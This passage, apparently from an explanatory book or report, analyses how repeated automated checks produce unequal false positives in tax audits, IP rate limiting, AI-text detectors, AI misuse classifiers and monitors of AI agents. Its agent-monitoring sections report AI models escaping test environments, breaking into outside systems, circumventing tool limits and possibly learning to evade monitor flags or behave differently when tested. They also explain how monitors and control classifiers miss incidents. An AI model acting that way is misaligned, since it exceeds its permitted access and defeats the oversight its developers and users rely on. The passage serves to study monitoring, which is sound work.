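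The first method counts each person partly as Black and partly as not, in proportion to the probability. It gives audit rates of 0.74% and 0.48%, a ratio of 1.6, which is too low because many non-Black people are counted mostly as Black and many Black people mostly as non-Black. The second method compares the audit rates of the two sets of 1,000, which are 0.79% and 0.37%, and extends the trend to probabilities of 100% and 0%. This gives exactly the true rates of 1% and 0.3%. But if living in a mainly Black neighbourhood raises everyone's chance of an audit, the second method attributes that effect to race and overstates the gap. The true gap lies between the two estimates under assumptions that the researchers checked against voter records from North Carolina, where people state their race.

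Roughly three-quarters of the racial disparity in audits arose because, among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers, the IRS audited Black claimants more often than others. Only about a seventh arose because Black taxpayers claim the credit more often.

A higher audit rate could reflect more errors on those returns, as with the builders in the earlier tax example. To test this, Elzayn and colleagues used about 70,000 returns that the IRS had picked at random and audited for research. Because the returns were picked at random, the audits show how much tax people in each group fail to report. The researchers then used these returns to simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit.

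If the agency audited the credit claimants who had underpaid the most tax, it would not audit Black claimants at a higher rate than others. The disparity appeared when the simulated agency pursued other goals, such as keeping down the *no-change rate*, the share of audits that find nothing wrong and so are false positives.

An agency that tries to avoid fruitless audits of honest taxpayers can end up directing its audits towards small mistakes. Suppose it can audit 100 returns. Among simple returns, 90% have an error, worth $1,000 on average. Among complicated ones, half have an error, worth $10,000 on average. If the agency audits the simple returns, it finds nothing wrong in 10 cases and recovers $90,000. If it audits the complicated ones, it finds nothing wrong in 50 and recovers $500,000. To keep fruitless audits low, it would choose the simple returns.

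The gap also widened in the simulations when the agency looked for wrongly claimed credits instead of all underpaid tax, or when it limited how many of the more complex claims, such as those with business income, it audited. Complex claims take more skill and time to examine, whereas the agency can question a simple one by post. Each choice has an administrative reason, and none involves race. The letters still burden poor families, who may lose a credit they are entitled to if they do not send documents in time.

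Random audits, the study's benchmark, may find some kinds of error more reliably than others, because an auditor can check whether a child lived with a parent more easily than whether a builder hid cash payments. If the audits understate evasion by people with business income, a policy aimed at the largest underpayments would shift audits away from Black taxpayers even further than the simulations suggest. The threefold gap is in audits of all taxpayers, and the gap among those whose returns were correct would have to be calculated separately.

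In May 2023, IRS commissioner Daniel Werfel told the US Senate that the agency's early research supported the finding that Black taxpayers may be audited at higher rates than their share of the population would suggest. That September, the agency said it would substantially reduce its audits by mail of people claiming the Earned Income Tax Credit.

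## Automated checks on internet and AI users

The tax agency's software scores almost everyone once a year. Websites and AI services check people every time they load a page or send a message, so heavy users go through far more checks than occasional ones. People who share a connection or an account can also suffer for what others on it do.

### Many people behind one address

Every device that goes online sends its traffic from an IP address, a number that lets other computers reply to it. To control abuse, a website may limit each address to 100 requests a minute, which is called *rate limiting*, or block an address that has sent spam. Both measures assume that an address belongs to one person or household.

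That assumption is wrong for much of the world. IPv4, the older address format, allows only about 4.3 billion addresses, and the registries that allocate them had run out of spare ones by the early 2010s. The largest blocks had gone to organisations in North America and Europe decades earlier. Providers with too few addresses put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single one, using carrier-grade network address translation (CGNAT). Customers don't choose this and usually don't know about it.

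Suppose one customer in 1,000 has a computer infected with software that attacks websites, and a site blocks every address an attack comes from. The site never blocks an uninfected household that has its own address. But if an uninfected household shares an address with 499 other customers, there is a 39% chance that at least one of them is infected and the site blocks all 500.

*One IP address, many users*, an October 2025 study by Giotsas and Fayed of Cloudflare, a company that filters traffic for websites, measured how websites treat shared addresses. The researchers first had to identify these addresses, because nothing in a web request shows that its address is shared. They traced the path of data from more than 9,000 test devices around the world, looking for an extra layer of address translation inside the provider's network, known as CGNAT. They also searched public address records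 for abbreviations such as "cgn" and collected the addresses of commercial privacy services. This gave them more than 200,000 CGNAT addresses, 180,000 privacy-service addresses and nearly 900,000 addresses with a single customer. They trained a program on 70% of these to recognise each type by its traffic, and it classified the rest with 98% accuracy.

Cloudflare's customers rate-limited CGNAT addresses three times as often as other addresses. Bot traffic does not seem to explain the difference. Bots sent 4.8% of the requests from the median CGNAT address and 4.7% from the median address of other kinds. The mean was 7% for CGNAT addresses and 13.1% for the others, some of which sent only bot traffic. These figures rely on Cloudflare's own bot detector, which may miss some bots. A shared address also sends more requests in total, so a site that counts requests per address will count more legitimate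 and unwanted requests from it. Giotsas and Fayed give the ratio of three but not the rates behind it, so a user's chance of being rate-limited is unknown.

In *Detecting and Characterizing Massively Shared IP Addresses*, Hsu, Pearce and colleagues (2026) measured how many people this could affect. Their test finds addresses that at least 50 to 100 customers share. It works because one household's traffic is erratic, while the combined traffic of a hundred households rises and falls smoothly each day. These addresses made up 1.6% of active IPv4 addresses in the logs of a large content network but sent 41% of its IPv4 requests. Their share of requests was more than half in Africa, Asia and Oceania, and 92% in Ethiopia, compared with 32% in North America and 29% in Europe.

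The newer IPv6 system has enough addresses for everyone, but in Africa less than 20% of the heavily shared traffic came from customers who also had IPv6. Hsu and colleagues did not measure rate limiting, but together the two studies suggest that the threefold difference mostly affects poorer countries.

### Essays and AI detectors

An AI-text detector estimates whether AI wrote a piece of text. Schools and universities use detectors to check students' work, and a flag can start a misconduct case. Students on some courses hand in many more essays than students on others, so their work is checked more often.

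Researchers can measure false positives by testing detectors on essays from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, since people almost certainly wrote them. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, this way on university application essays. Both had very low false positive rates per essay when the researchers counted only the label "AI". When they also counted the label "mixed" and accepted less confident results, GPTZero's rate rose about tenfold. Rates were higher per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submits several essays.

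*Style as a Confound* (2026) tested AI detectors on the same academic writing, written from 2018 to 2022 by non-native English speakers. False positive rates ranged from less than 1% to nearly 100%, so a student's risk of being wrongly flagged depends heavily on which detector the university buys.

Suppose an engineering student submits 8 essays during a degree and a history student submits 60. All the essays are honest, and the university checks every one.

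| False positives per essay | One or more flags, 8 essays | One or more flags, 60 essays | Two or more flags, 8 essays | Two or more flags, 60 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 5.8% | 0.003% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 45% | 0.3% | 12% |
| 5% | 34% | 95% | 5.7% | 81% |

Even a 1% false positive rate would flag nearly half of honest history students at least once before they graduate. A misconduct panel that treats a second flag as confirmation would unintentionally be applying a strikes rule, and the history student would be about 45 times as likely to be caught by it.

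#### Writers who are flagged more per essay

Some students may also face a higher error rate on each essay. In a 2023 study by Weixin Liang and colleagues, described in *Who Wrote This?* (2026), seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for TOEFL, an English test. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to enrich the essays' vocabulary, the average fell to 11.6%. Many detectors treat predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to use more common words.

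This evidence is weak for today's detectors. *Who Wrote This?* warns that the results may not apply to current systems, and *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) points out that the dataset was small. Newer results in *Style as a Confound* suggest that the problem now depends on the detector's design. Detectors that rely on how predictable each word is still misclassified most of the texts by non-native writers, while a more conservative kind misclassified almost none.

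The 2023 results also show that detectors often make the same mistakes. If the seven had erred independently, at most about three of the 91 essays would have been flagged by all of them, but 18 were. A teacher who runs a suspicious essay through a second detector therefore gets less confirmation than it seems. Mistakes probably also repeat across one student's essays, since the student's writing style carries over. If so, the table overstates the risk for most students and understates it for a few, who will be flagged repeatedly throughout their degrees.

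Detectors perform much worse on short answers, so a course that replaces one long essay with ten short ones increases both the number of checks and the error rate. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) notes that detectors give one score that does not separate text AI wrote from text it helped with. A student who uses AI to correct grammar, as their university allows, can therefore still be flagged.

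### Blocked requests on AI services

AI companies run *misuse classifiers* to detect requests that could help someone do serious harm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sells one model under two names. Claude Fable is open to everyone and has strict classifiers for cybersecurity and biology, while Claude Mythos has looser ones and is available only to approved users. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable, a less capable Claude model usually answers instead.

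According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with a biology classifier that was far too broad and blocked almost all biology queries. It judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that a narrower classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. In August 2026 it introduced a more precise version, which cut biology-related blocks by about 85%. People asking about symptoms or lab results benefited most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model.

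Working biologists are blocked more than other users because they send more biology requests and because more of those requests are on restricted subjects. Defensive and harmful work can look identical. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic snake venom. Security researchers have the same problem, since testing a company's defences means attacking them.

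When a classifier blocks a virologist's request, the block counts as correct if the classifier is meant to detect restricted biology, but as a false positive if it is meant to detect intent to cause harm. Anthropic uses the first standard, so its false positive count leaves out most of the blocks that professional researchers encounter. Accuracy reports likewise count overdiagnosed cancers as correct detections.

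The published figures also show how much blocking has changed, but not how often it happens. In September Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported about 60% fewer interventions by cybersecurity classifiers per session of Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of that fall came from a rule change that let Fable look for software vulnerabilities, though not write programs that exploit them. In November Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early tests, with falls of 60% for cybersecurity and 40% for biology (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Penetration testing, meaning authorised attacks on a client's systems, and most biology research remained blocked. These are large improvements, but nobody outside the company can work out how often Fable blocks legitimate requests without knowing how many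 of them users sent.

On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming ability, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The underlying model is the same, so the safeguards should account for most of the gap. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) argues that the cybersecurity classifiers were interrupting tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. For the 5.2 models, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports a gap of only 0.7 points, but on a different benchmark, so the two figures don't show a trend.

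#### Access for approved researchers

Researchers can apply for looser safeguards through two programmes, one for life scientists and one for security professionals. Both now give access to Mythos 5.2. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels:

| Level | Work it allows | Who can apply | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, checking vulnerabilities | Organisations and individuals | Two days |
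| Red Team | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations only | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations only, with review involving the US government | None |

Individuals need a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A small testing firm without a recognised accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. These are reasonable checks on people who want a powerful hacking tool, but they favour established firms. A freelance penetration tester can't get the Red Team level, and nobody on Claude's free plan can join.

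Anthropic also warns that approved users may still run into some blocks. Members must normally let the company keep their data so that it can monitor for misuse. The programme therefore reduces wrongful blocks by asking researchers to accept closer scrutiny of who they are and what they do.

### From flags to bans and police reports

Users get a weaker answer when a request is blocked, and they can lose their account if they are flagged repeatedly. Anthropic lists repeated violations of its usage policy as a reason for banning people. It also warns customers of its API, which lets other companies build Claude into their products, when violations across their whole account reach certain thresholds. It does not give these thresholds on its help page.

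An API account, like a shared internet address, can collect false flags from many users. Suppose a tutoring app has 10,000 students, who each send 100 harmless requests a year, and the classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of them. The app's account would collect 1,000 false flags a year, whereas a student with a personal account would collect one every ten years on average. The app would therefore reach a threshold based on the number of flags much sooner than the student, though a threshold based on the share of requests flagged would treat them alike. Members of an organisation can also lose access when Anthropic pauses the organisation's account, even if their own accounts are in good standing.

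A single flag may lead to police involvement. US law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to police. Anthropic sent NCMEC 15,079 reports between January and June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In 12,614 cases, software had matched a file to a known image, a method that rarely makes mistakes. Another 2,018 came from a classifier that looks for previously unrecorded images, which it has to identify from their content. A parent who uploads a photograph of a child's rash could plausibly trigger it. Anthropic does not publish how many of these reports were mistaken.

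Threats of violence are handled differently. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it sends conversations in which users plan to harm others to human reviewers, who can ban the account and may contact police if they see an imminent threat of serious physical harm. Without human review, a single message that a novelist wrote for a villain could bring police to the novelist's home. Anthropic's transparency page does not include the number of times its staff have contacted police on their own initiative.

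#### What the appeal figures show

Anthropic publishes the number of accounts it bans, the appeals it receives and the bans it reverses.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% |
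| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% |

Bans rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026, and successful appeals rose about 25-fold. The company may have made more mistakes, or its reviewers may have become more willing to correct them. The campaign site No AI Lockout, which collects complaints from banned users, argues that people have no real remedy when all they can do is submit a form that goes unanswered.

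The appeal figures aren't enough to calculate an error rate, because only 3.5% of the people banned in early 2026 appealed. If everyone who didn't appeal deserved the ban, the company wrongly banned 42,000 accounts, or 0.4%. If the bans that nobody appealed were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the number would be about 1.2 million. The actual number is probably much nearer the lower figure, since people who run fake accounts seldom appeal, but some wronged users give up without appealing, and reviewers can wrongly reject an appeal. Estimates based only on appealed bans are subject to verification bias, which also affects medical screening.

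The figures also combine bans on accounts created in unsupported countries with bans for misuse. Anthropic doesn't publish how many bans fall into each group, how many flags lead to a typical ban, or whether biologists, security researchers or heavy users lose their accounts more often. Without this information, outsiders can't measure how unequal exposure affects bans.

### The case for checking heavy users more closely

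AI companies have a serious argument for paying more attention to people who often ask about dangerous subjects. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon must ask about biology, and if they are skilled, they will present the work as ordinary research. Anthropic cites a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programmes. Even a small chance of preventing catastrophic harm may justify many false alarms.

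Suppose a service has 10,000 biologists who each send 1,000 requests a year, and 990,000 other users who each send 10. One person in each group is planning harm, so a biologist is about 100 times as likely as another user to be a culprit. The classifier wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests. Each culprit sends 20 harmful requests, of which the classifier catches 18.

| | Biologists | Other users |
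|---|---|---|
| Chance that a given person is a culprit | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 990,000 |
| False flags in a year | 10,000 | 9,900 |
| Correct flags in a year | 18 | 18 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Innocent people with three or more flags | About 800 | Probably none |

A flag on a biologist is no more reliable than a flag on anyone else, though the company is right that a biologist is more likely to be a culprit. Biologists are 100 times as likely to be dangerous and also send 100 times as many harmless requests, so the two effects cancel out. If the company banned everyone with three flags, it would ban about 800 innocent biologists to stop one culprit, but among the other users it would probably ban only the culprit.

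Closer checking can still work if the company allows for how much each person uses the service. A higher threshold of ten flags a year would still catch a culprit with 18 and would almost never catch an innocent biologist by chance, but it would miss a culprit who asked for help only five times. In practice, errors also repeat for the same person, so a vaccine researcher whose work resembles weapons research might reach ten flags within a month. The number of flags is then weak evidence of wrongdoing, and someone has to read the requests or check the person's credentials, as the access programmes do.

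The harm a mistake does matters as much as its likelihood. Sending a harmless question to a slightly weaker model does little harm, so a company can reasonably accept many such mistakes to make a catastrophe less likely. It needs much better evidence before it bans a scientist or contacts the police.

Determined culprits can also avoid heavy use of any one account. Anthropic says that groups trying to copy its models' abilities often use thousands of fake accounts. Someone planning an attack could spread requests the same way to keep each account below the flagging threshold, while an honest biologist who does all their work on one account gets flagged.

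## Monitors of AI agents

Classifiers on a chatbot check one message at a time, but an AI agent may run hundreds of commands to finish one job, and a monitor may check most of them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the typical method, in which one AI agent reviews another's actions and the reasoning text that the other writes while planning them. Some monitors work live and can block an action before it happens, but they can also interrupt legitimate work. Others read transcripts, the records of what an agent did, after the run is over, and these reviews largely determine how much misbehaviour a company knows about.

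### Automatic approval in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask its users to approve each command and file change. They accepted 93% of these requests, and people who approve that often stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that approves or refuses requests instead. Vorwerck reported in *Running auto mode in production* (2026) that this was the default setting by August 2026.

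Most actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files freely, because that changes nothing, and it can edit files inside the user's project, because the user can review those edits later. Operating system commands, web requests, changes to files elsewhere and calls to outside tools go to the classifier, which first makes a quick yes-or-no judgment that leans towards blocking. If it would block the action, the same model reasons it through before deciding. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't sway it with a plausible excuse.

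Anthropic tested the system on 10,000 real actions by agents working for its own staff. The quick judgment alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second look cut that to 0.4%, or about 40 actions, but it also let more dangerous actions through. Of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone further than its user wanted, the quick judgment alone missed 6.6% and the full system missed 17%.

With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The test also has a form of verification bias, because Anthropic took the cases from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later. The test therefore omits overreach that nobody noticed, which the classifier may also be worse at catching.

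The 0.4% error rate may understate the rate per check, because Anthropic does not say whether the 10,000 actions include file reads and project edits, which the classifier never checks. If half of the actions were such reads and edits, the rate per check would be 0.8%. The classifier also ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time, and newer models may do better.

As with facial recognition, most blocks could be mistakes even though the error rate is low. If 1 in 1,000 actions is dangerous, then out of 10,000 actions the monitor would correctly block about 8 of the 10 dangerous ones and wrongly block about 40 harmless ones. This is tolerable only because a wrongful block usually does little harm, since the agent is told the reason and looks for another way to do the job.

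### From one action to a whole run

The table takes 0.4% as an illustrative false-flag rate for each checked action and assumes that the errors are independent.

| Checked actions in a run | Average false flags | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.08 | 7.7% | 0.007% |
| 50 | 0.2 | 18% | 0.11% |
| 200 | 0.8 | 55% | 4.7% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 98% | 76% |

A run with 200 checks is about seven times as likely as one with 20 to be falsely flagged at least once. If a run is stopped at its third flag, the one with 200 checks is nearly 700 times as likely to be stopped by mistake.

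Claude Code has a more forgiving rule. It stops the agent and asks the user what to do after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. With independent errors, a run with 200 checks would have about a 1 in 80,000 chance of three false blocks in a row, and practically no chance of 20 in total. Because the limit of 20 stays the same however long the agent works, it would wrongly stop about 0.03% of runs with 2,000 checks but about half of those with 5,000.

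The errors are unlikely to be independent. An agent that has just been blocked will probably try something similar, and a classifier that misread the user's instructions once may misread them again. Suppose the classifier wrongly blocks a new action 0.4% of the time, and each attempt after a wrongful block has a 50% chance of being wrongly blocked too. Then about 2% of runs with 20 checks and 18% of runs with 200 end in three wrongful blocks in a row. The risk of a wrongful stop is far higher than it would be if the errors were independent, but it now grows roughly in proportion to the length of the run.

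Some monitors act on a single flag. In 2026 Anthropic learned that Claude had broken into real computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a classifier built in response that looks for models trying to escape a test environment. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a human. If it wrongly flagged 0.4% of checks, it would wrongly end more than half of tests with 200 checks. Anthropic gives no error rate, and the real one is probably much lower. Researchers can also restart a test, so a strict rule does little harm here compared with the harm an escape could do.

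### Who bears the cost

When a monitor wrongly flags an action, the person who gave the agent its job bears the consequences. Someone at the keyboard can approve the action and carry on. If the agent is running unattended, as in an automatic overnight job, Claude Code ends the process after too many blocks, leaving the work unfinished. Users with long tasks are therefore more likely to be wrongly stopped, and the stop often does more harm.

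The kind of work an agent does affects its risk of a false flag as much as the length does. Suppose a programmer's agent and a system administrator's agent each take 200 actions. The programmer's agent reads files or edits the project in 150 of them and runs commands in the other 50, while the administrator's agent runs commands on other machines in all 200. Because the classifier checks the commands but not the file reads or project edits, the chance of at least one false flag is 18% for the programmer's run and 55% for the administrator's. Dividing a job among subagents also adds checks, since the classifier reviews each handover of work and the results that come back.

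The administrator may also face a higher error rate per check. Claude Code comes with more than twenty blocking rules, which cover disabling logs, scheduling recurring tasks, searching for stored passwords, running code copied from outside the project and changing live systems. Administrators and security testers do some of these things every day, while a web designer rarely needs to. By default, Claude Code also treats everything outside the user's current project as untrusted, including the user's own company servers. Users can add those servers as trusted and write exceptions, which helps those who know how.

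People who use unusual programming languages or tools probably also get more false flags, though this is an inference. The classifier has presumably learned more about common tools than rare ones. One standard exception lets the agent install packages that the project already lists, which helps little in a language with no standard way to list them. Anthropic publishes a single error rate, measured on its own employees' work, so outsiders cannot check how the rate varies between languages or professions.

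There is good reason for stricter checks on administrators, since a mistaken deletion on a live server does more damage than one in a draft. Their agents may also overreach more often because they have more opportunities to, so a high number of blocks does not by itself show that the classifier is unfair to administrators.

### How many incidents a company finds

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic responded by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its own security tests and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A configuration mistake had connected the tests to the internet, although Claude had been told it had no access. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi objects that Anthropic relies on its monitoring to notice serious misbehaviour, yet it missed these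 cases until OpenAI's disclosure prompted the search.

The search missed some transcripts. Anthropic's staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then ran a much larger search, covering about 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), this search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

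Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is about 21 per million, while four in 481 million is less than one per hundred million. The second rate is about 2,500 times lower, although Claude's behaviour had not changed. The higher rate covers security tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and the lower one includes a vast number of tasks where a break-in was unlikely or impossible. Neither is much use for judging an ordinary customer's agent. A follow-up letter published by Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives asked Anthropic which period, models and kinds of test the 141,006 runs covered, and without those details the number is hard to interpret.

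The wider search is still reassuring, because it covered more than 3,000 times as many transcripts and should have found at least some serious incidents if many had remained hidden. But finding all four known incidents is a weak test of the search, since a method that catches only two-thirds of such incidents would still find all four about one time in five. The four also came from the same outside partner's tests, so they were probably alike, and the search may be worse at finding other kinds.

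Whether milder misbehaviour is found depends even more on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form on a real website, accessing restricted data and using link-shortening services to get round a limit on its web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it had identified "to date" had minimal effects. In August, it had extended its transcript monitoring to most other uses of its advanced agents inside the company. The cases published in October do not by themselves show that Claude was behaving worse than in the spring, when Anthropic monitored less.

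Before the summer, Anthropic ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts for most tests. Its monitoring of internal traffic was also uneven. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers this monitoring in an appendix. According to a security blogger's summary, ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the monitored share ranges from 0.02% to 100% depending on the type of traffic, and about 50 runs a week reach human reviewers. At that rate, reviewers can confirm incidents in at most about 2,600 runs a year, however badly agents behave.

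In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed, for METR, Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of monitoring or training. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, so they could not check the monitoring itself. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but made no redactions.

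If a monitor records nothing, its logs show no violations. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons did not work on the platforms where outside contractors rate its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of flags. About 50,000 people had access. About 133 million exchanges therefore added no flags to the company's records, whatever the contractors typed. These were people's chats rather than agents' runs, but turning off the logging of an agent monitor would affect a count of flags in the same way.

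### What companies' figures cannot show

METR estimated that 75% to 94% of OpenAI's internal agent traffic from its stronger models was eligible for monitoring, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Group METR Finds Flaws in OpenAI's Internal Monitoring System* (2026). This range measures how much traffic a monitor could have reviewed, not how much misbehaviour it would catch. It may not be comparable with Anthropic's percentages, because the companies may count different kinds of traffic.

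Differences in monitoring coverage can easily affect incident counts more than differences in behaviour do. Suppose two companies each run 100 million agent tasks a year, and 1 in 100,000 includes an unauthorised action, so each has 1,000 incidents. Both companies' monitors catch 80% of the incidents in the tasks they review. If one company reviews 90% of its tasks, it finds 720 incidents. If the other reviews 1%, it finds 8 and looks 90 times safer. Similarly, hospitals that searched hardest for blood clots looked worse because they found more of them.

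Companies may also report incident rates in different units. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, by hugobowne, summarises Anthropic's figures for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which got round restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single model response, and an agent may produce hundreds in one run. If a run has 200 completions, a rate of 0.01% would affect about 2% of runs if the incidents are spread evenly, and far fewer if several tend to happen in the same run. Another company that reported the same behaviour per run could appear up to 200 times worse.

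Companies also decide what counts as an incident and which incidents to publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* comes closer to a common standard, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in one assessment of their internal agents over the same four weeks. Comparing their rates of misbehaviour would also require the same tasks, the same definition of an incident and equally thorough searches. Without these, a public tally of AI incidents by company partly reflects how willing each company is to look for incidents and publish them.

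### Training a monitor on its own flags

Reviewers read the runs that the monitor flagged, and their verdicts can be used to improve it. If the company uses only those verdicts, the monitor gets better at avoiding false flags, but the data include none of the incidents it missed, because reviewers never see them. As in the urn models of policing, the system's past flags determine the data available for improving it.

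Suppose agents make 100 harmful deletions and 100 harmful data transfers in a month. An early monitor catches 80 of the deletions and 20 of the transfers, roughly at random. Reviewers confirm all 100 flags, and the company treats every unread run as harmless. The records now correctly label 80% of the harmful deletions and 20% of the harmful transfers.

The company trains a new monitor on these records and sets it to flag any action that is more likely than not to be harmful. If the new monitor can tell deletions from transfers but can't distinguish one deletion or one transfer from another, it gives every deletion an 80% chance of being harmful and every transfer a 20% chance, so it flags all deletions and no transfers. The next month's records contain no harmful transfers, and an auditor who relied on those records would conclude that agents had stopped making harmful transfers.

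Reviewers' mistakes can strengthen the loop. Anthropic uses automated monitors to find flaws in its training environments, the simulated tasks on which its models practise. It found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use too long. If a company trained its monitor on such verdicts, the monitor would learn to ignore real problems. No one appears to have published a measurement of this kind of loop in agent monitoring, so its strength in practice is unknown.

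The loop could also make exposure less equal. If security engineers' runs produced more flags last month, a company might review more of their runs this month, find more to question, and take that as confirmation that the extra review was warranted. The original extra flags could have come entirely from longer runs or from work that resembles an attack.

### How far the comparison with people holds

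The arithmetic of repeated checks applies to agents as well as couriers. So does detection bias, because a company can count only the misbehaviour it finds. But agents are much easier to study than people. A police force can't recover a list of everyone its officers walked past last January, but Anthropic found the fourth incident by searching January's transcripts in August. A company that keeps complete logs already has the denominator that police records often lack, and only has to count and publish it.

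Even with complete logs, someone must choose what to read. Human reviewers reading 50 transcripts a week would need many thousands of years to get through 481 million, so AI models will do nearly all of the reading. As with untested patients in medicine, a transcript that nobody examined is not evidence of good behaviour.

Researchers can also repeat an agent's run, which they cannot do with a person's walk through a town. They could give an agent the same task 1,000 times and have experts check every action, including those the monitor let through. This would show whether the monitor makes more errors on administrators' work or the agent overreaches more often when doing that work. Anthropic is already rerunning its models with targeted changes to the test environment to find out why they broke into real systems. The method is weaker if a model behaves differently when it recognises a test,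 and Anthropic's *Risk Report* lists this as a limitation.

Monitoring can change an agent's behaviour, as patrols can change people's. If a company penalises a model during training for behaviour that a monitor flags, the model may learn to avoid the flag without learning to avoid the behaviour. Anthropic modified its escape classifier before using it in training environments, to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the monitor.

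Any unfairness in false flags is between users, because a falsely flagged agent does not lose a job or a reputation, and the user can usually start another copy. An audit should therefore count the false flags and lost work each user can expect, as well as the errors per action.

The biggest difference between monitoring AI agents and monitoring people is that agents can be copied. Suppose a company runs the same maintenance job every night on 500 servers, with a separate copy of the agent on each, and each job includes one command that the classifier checks. At an error rate of 0.4%, independent errors would block about two servers a night. But the copies will probably issue nearly the same command, so the classifier is likely to make the same decision about all of them. In the extreme case, where its decisions are always identical, there is a 99.6% chance that it never blocks any server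 and a 0.4% chance that it blocks all 500 every night until someone corrects the error.

The average error rate is the same in both cases, but a company in the unlucky 0.4% would find the monitor unusable while everyone else praised it. Clustering also makes test results less certain than they look, because 10,000 recorded actions that include hundreds of near-identical commands provide less information than 10,000 different ones. But it makes mistakes easier to fix, because one exception for the maintenance command would clear all 500 servers.

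## What should be equal, and what corrections achieve

The courier and the pensioner in the earlier example face the same software, which has a 0.5% error rate. The courier goes through 400 checks a year and the pensioner 100, so a three-strikes rule is about 23 times as likely to suspend the courier by mistake as the pensioner. People who accept this arithmetic still disagree about whether the result is unfair, because they have different views about what should be equal. It could be the error rate, the strength of evidence needed to act against someone, the balance of harm and benefit for a whole group, or the number of checks.

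### Equal error rates

Laboratories that test face recognition for the police mostly look for differences in error rates. Biometric Update's *UK MPs examine Met Police use of facial recognition* reports that the Metropolitan Police's live system produced eight false positives at thresholds of 0.60 to 0.62, with no statistically significant difference between groups. At 0.64 or higher it produced no false positives, even with 178,000 filler images on the watchlist. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, told MPs that the tests were a snapshot of one version of one system.

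In 2016 Hardt, Price and Srebro formalised this idea as *equalised odds*. The chance of being flagged must be the same in every group among innocent people, and likewise among guilty people. The standard is appealing because race should not raise anyone's risk of a false accusation, and because a software company can meet it without any say over where the cameras go.

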